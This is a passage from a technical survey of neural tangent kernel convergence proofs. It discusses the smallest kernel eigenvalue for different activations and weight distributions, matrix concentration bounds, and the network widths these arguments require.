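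Carvalho and colleagues replaced derivatives with differences such as σ(z + h) − σ(z). Suppose Σ u_i σ(w·x_i) is zero for all w. Shifting w in a direction perpendicular to one input leaves that input's term unchanged, so subtracting the original equation from the shifted one removes the term. Repeating this for all inputs but one shows that every order-(n − 1) difference of σ is zero. The only continuous functions with this property are polynomials of degree at most n − 2.

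Their kernel includes the output weights. With a Lipschitz activation, the argument also works for K, because the first subtraction removes the constant that g may equal.

For inputs of unit length, a power series shows more precisely which activations can fail. The Hermite polynomials h_0, h_1, h_2, … are a family of polynomials for which E[h_k(p)h_l(q)] is ρ^k when k = l and zero otherwise, where p and q are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Writing σ′ as Σ a_k h_k gives

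K_ij = c_σ Σ_k a_k² ρ_ij^(k+1), with ρ_ij = x_i·x_j.

The matrix with entries ρ_ij^k consists of the inner products of the k-th tensor powers, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Its diagonal entries are 1, and its off-diagonal entries tend to zero as k grows, provided no two inputs are equal or opposite. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) describes a short proof along these lines. If infinitely many coefficients of the series are non-zero, some power k in the series is large enough to make every off-diagonal entry smaller than 1/(n − 1) in absolute value. Each diagonal entry then exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is positive, and adding the other terms of the series cannot lower it.

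Jacot and colleagues gave a criterion that applies even when the data include opposite inputs. A kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere in every dimension exactly when its power series contains infinitely many even powers and infinitely many odd ones. The sine kernel ρ cosh(ρ)/e fails this criterion because it contains only odd powers. The kernels of ReLU and softplus contain infinitely many even powers but only one odd power, ρ itself, so their kernel matrices can remain positive definite with up to d opposite pairs. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) works on an open half-sphere, where no two points are opposite and infinitely many positive coefficients of either parity suffice. Appending a positive constant coordinate puts all inputs in such a half-sphere.

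### Two inputs close together

If two inputs are identical, two rows of K are identical, so λ0 is zero. As two distinct inputs approach each other, λ0 tends to zero at a rate that depends on the activation.

Take two unit inputs at a small angle θ and set c_σ to 1, as in the earlier example with the sine activation. The smallest eigenvalue belongs to opposite errors on the two inputs and equals

λ0 = ½ E|σ′(w·x_1)x_1 − σ′(w·x_2)x_2|².

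For a smooth activation, the two vectors in this formula differ by an amount proportional to θ, and squaring makes λ0 proportional to θ². The coefficient is (E[σ′(z)²] + E[σ″(z)²])/2, where z is standard normal. For sine, the two expectations sum to 1, so λ0 is about θ²/2.

With ReLU, a hidden unit is usually active for both of two nearby inputs or for neither. But if w·x_1 and w·x_2 have different signs, the unit is active for only one of them, and the difference between the two vectors has length 1. The signs differ with probability θ/π, so λ0 is about θ/(2π), which is much larger than θ²/2 when θ is small.

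The gap widens with more inputs. The last row of the table below is for ten unit vectors in a plane, spaced 18 degrees apart over half a circle so that no two are opposite.

| Inputs | λ0 for ReLU | λ0 for sine |
|---|---|---|
| Two, θ = 0.1 (about 6 degrees) | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Two, θ = 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.00005 |
| Two, 18 degrees apart | 0.072 | 0.047 |
| Ten, 18 degrees apart | 0.03 | 0.0000002 |

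For two inputs 18 degrees apart, λ0 differs little between the activations. Going from two inputs to ten divides λ0 by less than three for ReLU and by more than 200,000 for sine. With ten inputs, in gradient flow at infinite width, the slowest-decaying part of the error falls to 1% of its initial value by about time 170 with ReLU and about time 25 million with sine.

In the convergence theorem, a smooth activation reduces the required width by a factor of n², but a smaller λ0 partly offsets this benefit because the width also grows as 1/λ0⁴. For two inputs at θ = 0.01, λ0 is 32 times smaller for sine than for ReLU, which raises 1/λ0⁴ by a factor of about a million.

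### Lower bounds for many inputs

The power series also gives a lower bound on λ0. Let θ now be the smallest angle between the lines through the origin and any two inputs, so that nearly opposite inputs count as close. The off-diagonal entries of the k-th matrix have absolute value at most (cos θ)^k, which is less than e^(−kθ²/2). Once k exceeds 2 log(2n)/θ², these absolute values add up to at most ½ in each row, so the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is at least ½. Therefore λ0 is at least half the sum of the coefficients c_σ a_k² over all k > 2 log(2n)/θ².

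Panigrahi and colleagues give the decay of the coefficients a_k. For ReLU, whose slope is a step function, the coefficients fall like k^(−0.75), so the sum of their squares beyond k falls like 1/√k. This makes λ0 at least a constant times θ/√(log n), whatever the dimension. Two nearly equal inputs at angle θ limit λ0 to about θ/(2π), so this lower bound cannot be improved much. For tanh, the coefficients fall like e^(−c√k), and the lower bound is of order e^(−C√(log n)/θ), where c and C are constants. This bound shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/n if θ stays fixed, but it shrinks exponentially in 1/θ as θ tends to zero.

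These estimates are for infinite width. For ReLU networks of finite width, Panigrahi and colleagues state a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of order (δ/log n)^1.5, where δ is the sine of the smallest angle between two inputs. The bound requires a width of at least order n⁴/δ³, up to logarithmic factors.

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) proved bounds at smaller widths in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*. They assumed that the inputs lie on a sphere in three or more dimensions, and that each is at least δ from every other input and from that input's opposite. If the width is of order nd³/δ², the smallest eigenvalue of a ReLU network's initial kernel matrix is at least of order δ²/d³ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. This eigenvalue is at most of order δ′, the distance between the closest two inputs. Their kernel includes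 the output weights.

For n random points uniform on the sphere, the closest two are typically about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. The bounds then place the smallest eigenvalue between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to constants and logarithms. In three dimensions, these powers are 1/n² and 1/n. With 50,000 points in 101 dimensions, they are 0.65 and 0.81. The smallest eigenvalue stays at constant order as n grows, up to logarithms, if and only if the dimension grows at least as fast as log n.

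Earlier bounds relied on high-dimensional data. Karhadkar and colleagues summarise a 2021 theorem by Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar for deep ReLU networks with at least one layer of width about n. The theorem guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant for normalised inputs from a suitable distribution, provided the input dimension grows at least as fast as log n. A 2022 theorem by Bombari, Amani and Mondelli covers smooth activations and allows networks with only about √n units, up to logarithmic factors, but it requires an input dimension of at least order √n.

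### Smooth activations on low-dimensional data

The tiny λ0 in the ten-point example reflects a general limit for smooth activations, which Panigrahi and colleagues proved for tanh. If the inputs span a space of dimension d′, at most of order (log n)^0.75, then with high probability the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix is at most

e^(−c n^(1/(2d′))) for some constant c > 0.

In a fixed dimension, this bound falls faster than any power of 1/n. It also applies to every eigenvalue from about the (n/d′)-th largest onwards, so a large share of the n directions train extremely slowly. The average eigenvalue still stays above a positive constant, because a few large eigenvalues offset the many small ones. Gradient descent can still fit labels quickly if they lie mainly along the large-eigenvalue directions.

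The proof builds on the failure of polynomial activations. A polynomial of degree q can approximate the slope of tanh with an average error of about e^(−c√q) under the Gaussian distribution. Such a polynomial has about q^d′ terms in d′ variables. When n is sufficiently larger than this number, some combination of the inputs cancels the polynomial part, so only the approximation error contributes to u·Ku. The largest degree that n inputs can cancel is about n^(1/d′), which gives the exponent in the bound.

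This limit does not apply to ReLU because its derivative is a step function, which polynomials approximate poorly. The relevant measure of smoothness is the number of continuous derivatives. The exponential linear unit (ELU) has a continuous first derivative but a jump in its second, and Panigrahi and colleagues proved a lower bound of order δ³/(n⁸ log n) on its smallest eigenvalue. This bound is very small, but it shrinks only polynomially in n, whatever the dimension.

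*Beyond ReLU* (2025) finds a similar pattern for the kernel on the whole sphere and for networks of any depth. The smoother the activation, the faster the kernel's eigenvalues decay. They decay faster than any power law if the activation is infinitely smooth but not a polynomial, and only finitely many are non-zero if it is a polynomial. So for random inputs in a fixed dimension, an infinitely smooth activation also makes λ0 fall faster than any power of 1/n.

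High-dimensional data avoid this problem if the inputs are spread across the available dimensions. Panigrahi and colleagues considered data sets whose span has dimension at least n^γ for a constant γ > 0, and added a little Gaussian noise to each input within that span. With probability at least 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue for tanh is at least of order δ^(2/γ) n^(−3/γ). The noise rules out data sets in which most inputs lie in a small subspace and a few outliers account for the remaining dimensions. They also proved that sufficiently deep tanh networks do not need high-dimensional data.

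Zhu estimated λ0 numerically for tanh with inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, including the contribution of the output weights. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, ten draws of the inputs gave values between 0.048 and 0.066. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the range was 0.054 to 0.086. Doubling both the number of inputs and the dimension did not lower λ0.

Panigrahi and colleagues compared activations on low-dimensional data. They took 10 or 50 equally spaced points on a circle, placed them in ten dimensions and gave them random labels. They trained only the hidden weights of a network with a million hidden units. The eigenvalues stayed almost constant, so the experiment was close to the setting of the theory. ReLU reached zero training error much faster than the other activations, and ELU was faster than the smooth activations tanh and swish. ReLU and ELU also had larger initial eigenvalues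 than tanh and swish.

They then preprocessed 10,000 CIFAR10 images as described above. The separation δ was at least 0.1, and the images spanned far more than log n dimensions. ReLU again had the largest eigenvalues, but those of ELU and tanh were now similar, as the results for high-dimensional data suggest. ReLU also trained fastest with stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using 100,000 hidden units. In that experiment the eigenvalues changed considerably during training, so their initial values can explain the difference in training speed only in the first few steps.

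## What Gaussian initial weights contribute

Training starts from the kernel matrix K(0) of one randomly drawn network, but λ0 is defined from the population kernel matrix K, so the proof requires K(0) to be close to K. Gaussian weights help ensure this. They also make λ0 positive, make the entries of K depend only on the angles between inputs, let the proof proceed layer by layer, and keep the initial outputs moderate. Most of this also holds for other distributions.

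### The initial kernel matrix is an average

If the output weights are random signs, ±1, the entries of K(0) for the hidden weights are

K_ij(0) = (1/m) Σ_r c_σ (x_i·x_j) σ′(w_r·x_i) σ′(w_r·x_j).

The m terms are independent because the hidden units are, and each has mean K_ij. The slope is bounded, so for unit-length inputs every term lies between −B and B for some constant B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

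P(|K_ij(0) − K_ij| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−ms²/(2B²)).

The matrix has n² entries, so the probability that at least one of them is off by s or more is at most n² times this bound. Setting this product to δ gives s = B√(2 log(2n²/δ)/m).

A matrix stretches a vector by at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the difference K(0) − K, this is at most ns. The proof tolerates λ0/4, so it is enough that

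m ≥ 32B² (n²/λ0²) log(2n²/δ).

Du and colleagues obtained this width, of order n²/λ0² · log(n/δ), in 2018. Their printed proof gives each entry a failure probability of n²δ instead of δ/n², but the result is correct.

The argument never uses the shape of the Gaussian density. Large weights cause no problem here, because the activation's slope is bounded whatever the weights are. In the output layer, Gaussian weights make this step harder than random signs would, because each term is multiplied by a_r². With random signs, this factor is always 1. The reference theorem draws the output weights from a normal distribution, so the factor has mean 1 but no upper bound, and the proof needs a version of Hoeffding's inequality for unbounded quantities with thin tails.

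The bound is loose even in small cases. For the two inputs with the sine activation, λ0 is 0.360, and the bound requires about 6,600 units for a failure probability of 1%. At that width, a diagonal entry has a standard deviation of only 0.004, while the proof allows an error of 0.09 in the matrix.

### A sharper variance for the same step

The factor n² arises because the argument bounds each entry separately and then assumes that all the errors add up in the worst way. The matrix Bernstein inequality treats the matrix as a whole. Let the size of a matrix be the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Suppose K(0) is the average of N independent random matrices A_1, …, A_N with the same distribution, each within R of its mean in size. Then

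P(size of K(0) − E[K(0)] ≥ t) ≤ 4n exp(−Nt²/(2v + 2Rt/3)),

where v is any upper bound on the variance, meaning the size of E[(A_r − E[A_r])²]. This is the form that Zhu proved in Lean; textbook versions have 2n in place of 4n.

The crude choice is v = R². For tanh with both layers trained and unit-length inputs, R is at most 2n, so v = 4n² and the required width is again of order n² log(n/δ)/t². But the true variance is often much smaller. The eigenvalues of each A_r lie between 0 and 2n, so u·A_r²u is at most 2n times u·A_r u for every vector u. Averaging over the draw bounds the variance by 2n times the largest eigenvalue of the population matrix. If that eigenvalue stays bounded as n grows, the width for this step falls to order n log(n/δ)/t². If it grows in proportion to n, as it does when all inputs are similar, this argument gives no improvement.

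Zhu estimated the variance for tanh with 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, using 400,000 sampled weight vectors for each of ten sets of inputs. The estimates ranged from 16 to 26, compared with the crude value of 1,024. At deviation t = 0.3 and failure probability 0.01, replacing the crude value with these estimates reduced the estimated width from 400,108 neurons to a median of 8,903. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the width fell from 1,724,321 to a median of 16,797.

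A deviation of 0.3 is too large for the convergence proof. λ0 was at most 0.066 for the sets of 16 inputs, so K(0) could be within 0.3 of its mean and still have a zero eigenvalue. Keeping the deviation to about λ0/2 requires 33 to 61 million neurons using the crude variance, and 550,000 to 1.4 million using the sharper one.

The sharper variance also improves only one step of the proof. Controlling kernel drift still takes more than 10¹⁵ neurons for the same data. Lean has checked the inequality with the sharper variance but not the numerical estimates, and the main theorem still uses the crude value. The sharper variance is a classical refinement. Zhu noticed how much it helps because his Lean version of the inequality takes the variance as a separate argument.

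The variance has to be calculated for the actual inputs. For 16 inputs, also averaging over random inputs would make the sharper variance appear 268 times smaller than the crude one, whereas the median ratio for fixed inputs is 52. Tanh is an odd function, so replacing an input by its opposite flips the sign of some entries, which therefore cancel in an average over inputs but not for a fixed data set.

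### The initial output and paired units

The initial output on an input x is (1/√m) Σ a_r σ(w_r·x). The output weights a_r are independent with mean zero and variance 1, so the output has mean zero and variance E[σ(w·x)²] at any width m. If every output weight were +1, the contributions of softplus units would not cancel, and the initial output would grow like √m. Each unit contributes about 0.8 on average before the 1/√m scaling, so the output would start near 80 at width 10,000.

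The initial residual u(0) matters because the bound on weight movement is proportional to its length. Du and colleagues showed in 2018 that the expected squared length of u(0) is of order n. They used Markov's inequality, which needs only the mean, to bound the squared length by a constant times n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This accounts for one of the three powers of δ in their required width, n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³). With Gaussian output weights, each initial output is exactly normal once the hidden weights are fixed, and the normal distribution's thin tails improve the bound from order n/δ to order n log(n/δ). Output weights with random signs give the same improvement because the resulting outputs have similarly thin tails.

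Pairing the hidden units makes the network's initial output zero. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed this method, called antisymmetrical initialisation, in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. For one hidden layer, the method draws m/2 hidden units, copies each one, and gives the two copies opposite output weights. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the residual starts at exactly −y. The kernel matrix is the same as without the copies, because each entry contains the square of the output weight. The network can still learn, because the gradients of the two copies have opposite signs and the first step moves them apart.

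Pairing leaves only m/2 independent units, so the concentration step needs twice the total width. Zhu therefore counts pairs, and the width of 400,108 corresponds to 200,054 independent pairs. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) also uses paired Gaussian weights but treats all m units as independent in its analysis. This changes the required width by a factor of two but not its order.

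For Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the main benefit of pairing was lower error on new inputs. They studied networks that stay close to their linear approximation. In such a network, the trained function equals

(function learned from a zero start) + (initial output) − (function learned from a zero start when the initial output's values serve as labels).

The last two terms cancel on the training inputs but usually not elsewhere, so part of the random initial output remains in the trained network's output. If the initial output has mean zero, this remainder adds to the expected squared error on new inputs. In their experiments, pairing also sped up training and improved generalisation in networks outside this linear regime.

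Convergence itself does not require pairing. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) and *Optimal Convergence Rates for Neural Operators* (2024) both describe pairing as a simplification that their analyses could do without. The 2024 paper also draws the hidden weight vectors uniformly from the unit sphere instead of from a Gaussian.

### A machine-checked theorem for any distribution

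Zhu's theorem allows any probability distribution for the hidden units. It has five groups of hypotheses:

- The activation is differentiable and bounded, and its slope is bounded and Lipschitz. Lean has verified these conditions for tanh.
- The inputs have bounded length. The theorem does not mention parallel inputs.
- The draw picks a weight vector and a bias for each pair of units, independently of the other pairs. The two output weights are +1 and −1.
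- The smallest eigenvalue of the population kernel matrix, including the contribution of the output weights, is at least λ0 > 0.
- The width is large enough for the initial kernel matrix to concentrate, for each unit to move by less than 1, and for kernel drift to stay below λ0/4.

The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the gradient flow exists and is unique up to any chosen time, and the residual satisfies

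|u(t)|² ≤ |y|² e^(−λ0 t/2).

The decay exponent is half the one that the reference argument gives for gradient flow. The kernel matrix is a sum of two parts, one for each layer of weights, and Zhu applies the matrix Bernstein inequality to each part with a deviation of λ0/4. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least λ0/2 at the start. Drift during training can reduce it by another λ0/4, so it is guaranteed to stay at or above λ0/4, and the squared residual decays at twice that rate, λ0/2.

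Lean's mathematical library did not contain the matrix Bernstein inequality, so Zhu first had to prove it from Lieb's concavity theorem, a result about traces of matrix exponentials. The final version of the paper proves the bound on how far each unit moves, which the version submitted for review had assumed.

The initial weights can follow any distribution because tanh and its derivative are bounded, so each unit contributes a bounded matrix however large its weights are. The concentration step requires only this bound. The distribution affects the result only through λ0.

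Zhu gives an example in which λ0 is zero. The initial distribution puts all its probability on w = 0 and b = 0, and the activation is tanh, which has value 0 and slope 1 at zero. The population matrix then has entries x_i·x_j, as with a linear activation, so it has a zero eigenvalue whenever n exceeds d.

If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most d, the same starting point gives a positive λ0, and the theorem guarantees convergence without any randomness in the initial weights. Random weights are necessary only when the fixed start fails to make λ0 positive. The ±1 output weights are essential in this example because if they were zero as well, every gradient would be zero and training could not begin.

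### Draws from a finite set

The proof that λ0 is positive for one hidden layer relied on the Gaussian density being positive everywhere. If the activation is analytic, the density only needs to be positive on some small ball. The sum in that proof, Σ u_i σ′(w·x_i) x_i, is then analytic in w, so it vanishes everywhere if it vanishes on a ball. Drawing each weight uniformly from an interval around zero therefore also gives a positive λ0 for any number of non-parallel inputs.

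A distribution over finitely many weight vectors lacks this property. Each vector contributes a matrix of rank at most d to K, so K has rank at most Nd if there are N possible vectors. Zhu's point mass is the case N = 1. If each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, N is 2^d, which is small only in low dimensions.

The table compares three distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It uses the sine activation and the inputs (1, 0) and (½, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart. As before, c_σ is 1.

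| Distribution of each hidden weight | λ0 for the two inputs | λ0 for five or more non-parallel inputs in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.360 | Positive |
| Uniform between −√3 and √3 | 0.302 | Positive |
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 0.200 | Zero |

In the last row, the weight vector has four possible values. The derivative of sine is cosine, an even function, so opposite weight vectors contribute the same matrix. This leaves two different matrices, each of rank at most two, so K has rank at most four.

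Making the network wider does not solve this problem if the hidden and output weights both start as random signs. Two units that start with the same hidden and output weights receive the same gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. With two-dimensional inputs there are only eight kinds of unit, with 24 weights between them, so no network of this type, however wide, can fit arbitrary labels on more than 24 inputs. With d-dimensional inputs there are 2^(d+1) kinds, so the limit has no practical importance for images with 3,072 numbers.

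Golikov and Yang (2022), in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs*, give a more extreme comparison between random signs and Gaussian weights. Their network has a one-dimensional input, and each unit's input weight equals its output weight. The activation returns z if z is between −½ and ½, and otherwise 0. On the input 1, the network with ±1 weights outputs exactly 0 at every width. With Gaussian weights, the output tends to about 0.031 as the width grows. This activation is discontinuous, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it, but the table shows that the distribution also matters for smooth activations.

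### Rotation symmetry and angles

A standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution after any rotation. Each entry of K therefore depends only on the angle between the two unit-length inputs. The formula ρ cosh(ρ)/e for sine, the power series, and the lower bounds on λ0 in terms of the smallest angle all rely on this property.

Other distributions can make K depend on the orientation of the data. With random signs as weights and the sine activation, the diagonal entry of K is 0.292 for the input (1, 0) but 0.512 for (1, 1)/√2, although both inputs have length one. With Gaussian weights, the entry is 0.568 for both inputs. The Gaussian is the only distribution that has both independent coordinates and rotation symmetry. Weight vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere, for example, have rotation symmetry, but their coordinates are not independent.

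The difference shrinks in high dimensions if no single coordinate dominates the input, because w·x is then a sum of many small independent terms and is close to normal by the central limit theorem. For an input with 100 equal coordinates, random signs give a diagonal entry of 0.567, almost the Gaussian value. Golikov and Yang note that the input layer is insensitive to the exact distribution of its weights when inputs are high-dimensional and their entries look like independent draws from a single distribution.

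The rotation symmetry of Gaussian weights is useful for calculating λ0 and bounding it from below without knowing how the data are oriented. The convergence proof does not use the symmetry once it has a positive λ0.

### Passing from one layer to the next

In a deep network, the inputs to the second hidden layer are random because they depend on the first layer's random weights. Gaussian weights make this randomness manageable. Once the outputs of one layer are fixed, each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of them, using independent normal weights. This sum is exactly normal at any width, and the covariance between its values for two network inputs is the inner product of the previous layer's outputs for those inputs.

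Du and colleagues used this in 2019 to define the population kernel matrix recursively. Start with K⁽⁰⁾_ij = x_i·x_j. For each hidden layer h except the last, set

K⁽ʰ⁾_ij = c_σ E[σ(p)σ(q)],

where p and q are normal variables with mean zero and the variances and covariance given by K⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾. For the weights of the last hidden layer, the population kernel matrix has entries

K_ij = c_σ K⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾_ij E[σ′(p)σ′(q)],

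with the covariances of p and q now taken from K⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾. The constant c_σ is 1/E[σ(z)²] for a standard normal z, which keeps the diagonal entries of every K⁽ʰ⁾ equal to 1.

For sine, c_σ is 2.31, and a hidden layer changes the cosine between two inputs from ρ to sinh(ρ)/sinh(1). One layer lowers the cosine between the two inputs at 60 degrees from 0.5 to 0.443, so they move slightly apart. The smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.833 with one hidden layer to 0.898 with two.

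At finite width, the inner products of each layer's outputs differ slightly from their expected values, and these errors carry into the next layer. Du and colleagues had to track them through all the layers. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves explicit bounds, of order one over the square root of the width, on the distance between a random network's output distribution and its Gaussian limit. The result also covers recurrent and transformer-type networks.

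Gradients for the earlier layers bring a further difficulty because the backward calculation reuses the transposes of the forward weight matrices, so the two calculations are not independent. Heuristic derivations often assumed independence anyway, and *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* (Huang, Du and Xu, 2020) points out that the original proof by Jacot and colleagues also did so implicitly. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) proved that the tangent kernel converges for any architecture, and gave a commonly satisfied condition under which the independence assumption gives the correct limit. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the kernel of the last hidden layer, whose gradients contain no transposed hidden matrix.

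### Non-Gaussian weights between hidden layers

With non-Gaussian weights, a unit's sum is no longer exactly normal. Between hidden layers, the sum has m terms and becomes normal as the width grows, but in the first layer it has only d terms, and d stays fixed. Golikov and Yang generalised this distinction to infinitely wide networks without biases. In these networks, the weights between hidden layers affect training only through their mean and variance, while for input and output weights the whole distribution matters. If the initialisations of two such networks agree in these respects, stochastic gradient descent on the same batches produces the same function after any number of steps.

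The proof requires independent weights between hidden layers, with mean zero, variance 1/m and suitable bounds on the higher moments. Uniform and truncated normal weights qualify, and some practitioners prefer them because a Gaussian occasionally produces a very large weight, which can cause numerical problems. The proof also requires an activation with derivatives of every order, none growing faster than a polynomial. Softplus, tanh and sine qualify, but ReLU must first be smoothed slightly. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), which covers adaptive training methods, also requires smoother functions in its non-Gaussian setting than in its Gaussian one.

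We cannot use this rule to replace the Gaussian in the reference theorem for one hidden layer, because that network has only input and output weights. For deeper networks, the rule applies in the limit of infinite width and does not specify a width that guarantees a particular network will converge.

### Orthogonal weights

Orthogonal initialisation draws each weight matrix uniformly from the orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, and multiplies it by a constant. Unlike independent Gaussian weights, the entries are dependent, though uncorrelated, so the usual central limit theorem does not apply. Permuting the rows or columns leaves the matrix's distribution unchanged, so Huang and colleagues used a central limit theorem for sequences with this symmetry. They proved that the population kernel matrix is the same as for Gaussian weights, and that kernel drift is at most of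 order 1/√m if the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

Very wide networks trained with small step sizes should therefore train no faster from orthogonal initial weights than from Gaussian ones. Huang and colleagues found close agreement between the two initialisations in a tanh network of width 800 on CIFAR10 and a ReLU network of width 1,600 on MNIST.

They then trained much deeper tanh networks, with 50 to 200 layers, and chose the initial scale so that the activations were almost linear. With large step sizes, the networks with orthogonal weights reached 25% accuracy on CIFAR10 in fewer steps, and the advantage grew with depth. Orthogonal weights also gave a network with 100 layers of width 400 higher final test accuracy. The choice of initial weights can therefore matter a great deal in practice in ways the kernel argument does not capture.

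### Properties of the draw that the proof uses

For one hidden layer and an analytic activation, the convergence argument works with any random initial weights that meet three conditions. First, the units are independent, or at least the average over them concentrates. Second, the distribution of the hidden weights makes λ0 positive. If no two inputs are parallel, a positive density on some ball is enough for this. Third, the output weights have mean zero and thin tails, or the units come in pairs. An unbounded activation such as softplus also requires the hidden weights to have finite moments, so that the hidden layer's output has a predictable length. For ReLU, the proof also relies on w·x rarely being very close to zero.

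A uniform distribution on an interval around zero meets all these conditions. Replacing the Gaussian with it changes λ0, and therefore the guaranteed rate and the required width, but the loss still converges linearly to zero. Gaussian weights simplify the proof for deep networks at finite width because they make each layer's sums exactly normal. Any other distribution adds an approximation error that the proof would have to control.

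## What a Lipschitz and smooth activation contributes

The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix starts at or above 3λ0/4 with high probability, and the convergence proof requires it to stay at or above λ0/2. The conditions on the activation keep the change in the matrix within the difference, λ0/4. A bounded slope limits how fast each hidden unit's weights can move, and a bounded curvature limits how much that movement changes the matrix.

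The derivation is shortest for one hidden layer with fixed output weights of +1 or −1, inputs of length one and c_σ = 1. Here L denotes the bound on the activation's slope rather than the loss, so |σ′(z)| ≤ L. The bound on its curvature is β, so |σ′(z) − σ′(z′)| ≤ β|z − z′|. Sine has L = 1 and β = 1, softplus has L = 1 and β = 1/4, and the hyperbolic tangent has L = 1 and β ≈ 0.77.

### How far each unit moves

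The gradient of the output f(x_j) with respect to the weights of unit r is a_r σ′(w_r·x_j) x_j/√m, and its length is at most L/√m. Under gradient flow, the unit's velocity is minus the sum of these gradients over the examples, each multiplied by the error u_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its speed is at most

(L/√m) Σ_j |u_j| ≤ L√n |u|/√m.

Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue has stayed at or above λ0/2 up to time t. The residual then satisfies |u(s)| ≤ e^(−λ0 s/2) |u(0)| for every s up to t. The integral of e^(−λ0 s/2) over all s ≥ 0 is 2/λ0, so up to time t the unit travels a distance of at most

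R = 2L√n |u(0)|/(λ0√m).

This bound does not grow with the training time, because the unit's weights change more slowly as the errors shrink. The bound falls like 1/√m because in a wider network each unit has a smaller effect on the output and receives a smaller gradient.

Du and colleagues derived this bound for ReLU, where L = 1, in 2018, but their printed version lacks the factor 2. They integrated e^(−λ0 s), the decay of the squared residual, but the residual itself decays at half that rate. They use the correct rate in their appendix, where they analyse training both layers. The missing factor changes the required width by a factor of four and leaves the exponents unchanged. In their simulations, the largest distance any unit moved fell as the width increased, as the bound predicts.

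The bound R on the displacement of each unit's weights is loose. Across all m units, it allows a combined displacement of √m·R = 2L√n |y|/λ0. If the initial output is zero, the actual combined displacement tends to √S at infinite width, where S = Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i is the quantity from Arora and colleagues' bound on the error on new data. S is at most |y|²/λ0. For the two inputs with the sine activation and labels 1 and 0, √S is 1.43 and the bound on the combined displacement is 7.85. With 16 inputs, labels of ±1 and λ0 = 0.05, √S is at most 18 and the bound is 640.

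### How much the kernel matrix changes

With fixed output weights, the entries of the network's kernel matrix are

K_ij(t) = (1/m)(x_i·x_j) Σ_r σ′(w_r·x_i) σ′(w_r·x_j).

If unit r has moved by at most R, then w_r·x_i has changed by at most R, because x_i has length one. The slope σ′(w_r·x_i) has therefore changed by at most βR. To bound the change in the product of two slopes, change one slope at a time. Each change is at most βR and the other slope is at most L, so the product changes by at most 2LβR. The same bound holds for the average over the units, and so for every entry of the matrix. An n-by-n matrix with entries of at most this size stretches a vector by at most n times as much, which gives

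kernel drift ≤ 2nLβR.

This drift must stay below λ0/4, so R must be less than λ0/(8nLβ). Inserting the formula for R gives the required width:

m > 256 L⁴β² n³ |u(0)|²/λ0⁴.

The squared initial residual is of order n, so the width is of order n⁴/λ0⁴, which is the dominant term in the theorem.

The exponents are easiest to follow in √m, which is proportional to n²/λ0². One factor of n comes from summing the changes in the matrix entries. The other combines √n from summing the errors in the gradient with √n from the initial residual. One factor of 1/λ0 appears because slower decay gives the weights more time to move, and the other because a smaller eigenvalue allows less drift. Bounding the combined displacement of the weights directly, instead of unit by unit, lowers both exponents.

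The required √m contains two factors of the slope bound, one from the speed of the units and one from the product of slopes, and one factor of the curvature bound. The softplus log(1 + e^(sz))/s approaches ReLU as s increases. Its slope stays below 1, but its curvature reaches s/4, so the required width grows like s². The bound therefore fails for ReLU. The proof for ReLU instead relies on counting the units that a small movement can switch on or off.

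### Closing the circle

The movement bound assumes small drift, and the drift bound assumes small movement. For gradient flow, a first-exit argument resolves this circularity.

Let R* = λ0/(8nLβ) be the permitted movement, and take m large enough that R < R*. Suppose some unit eventually reaches a distance R* from its starting point. The weights move continuously, so there is a first time T at which this happens. Up to and including time T, every unit is within R* of its start, so the drift is at most λ0/4 and the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0/2. The movement bound therefore applies up to time T, so every unit stays within R of its start. Since R < R*, this contradicts the assumption that some unit is at distance R* at time T.

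No unit ever reaches the limit, so the smallest eigenvalue stays at or above λ0/2 and |u(t)|² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) |u(0)|² at all times. If the network is too narrow for R < R* to hold, this proof by contradiction fails, but training may still succeed.

Du and colleagues used the same argument in 2018, but their definition of the exit time mistakenly compares the squared distance, rather than the distance, with the limit.

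The argument also assumes that the gradient-flow equation has a solution. With a smooth activation, the velocity is a Lipschitz function of the weights on every bounded region, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives a unique solution for a short time. To extend it, Zhu changed the velocity outside a ball around the initial weights to make it Lipschitz everywhere. The modified equation has a solution for all times, and the movement bound shows that this solution never leaves the ball, so it also solves the original equation. For ReLU, the velocity jumps at some weights, so the equation is strictly a differential inclusion, which allows a set of velocities at those points.

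### Finite steps

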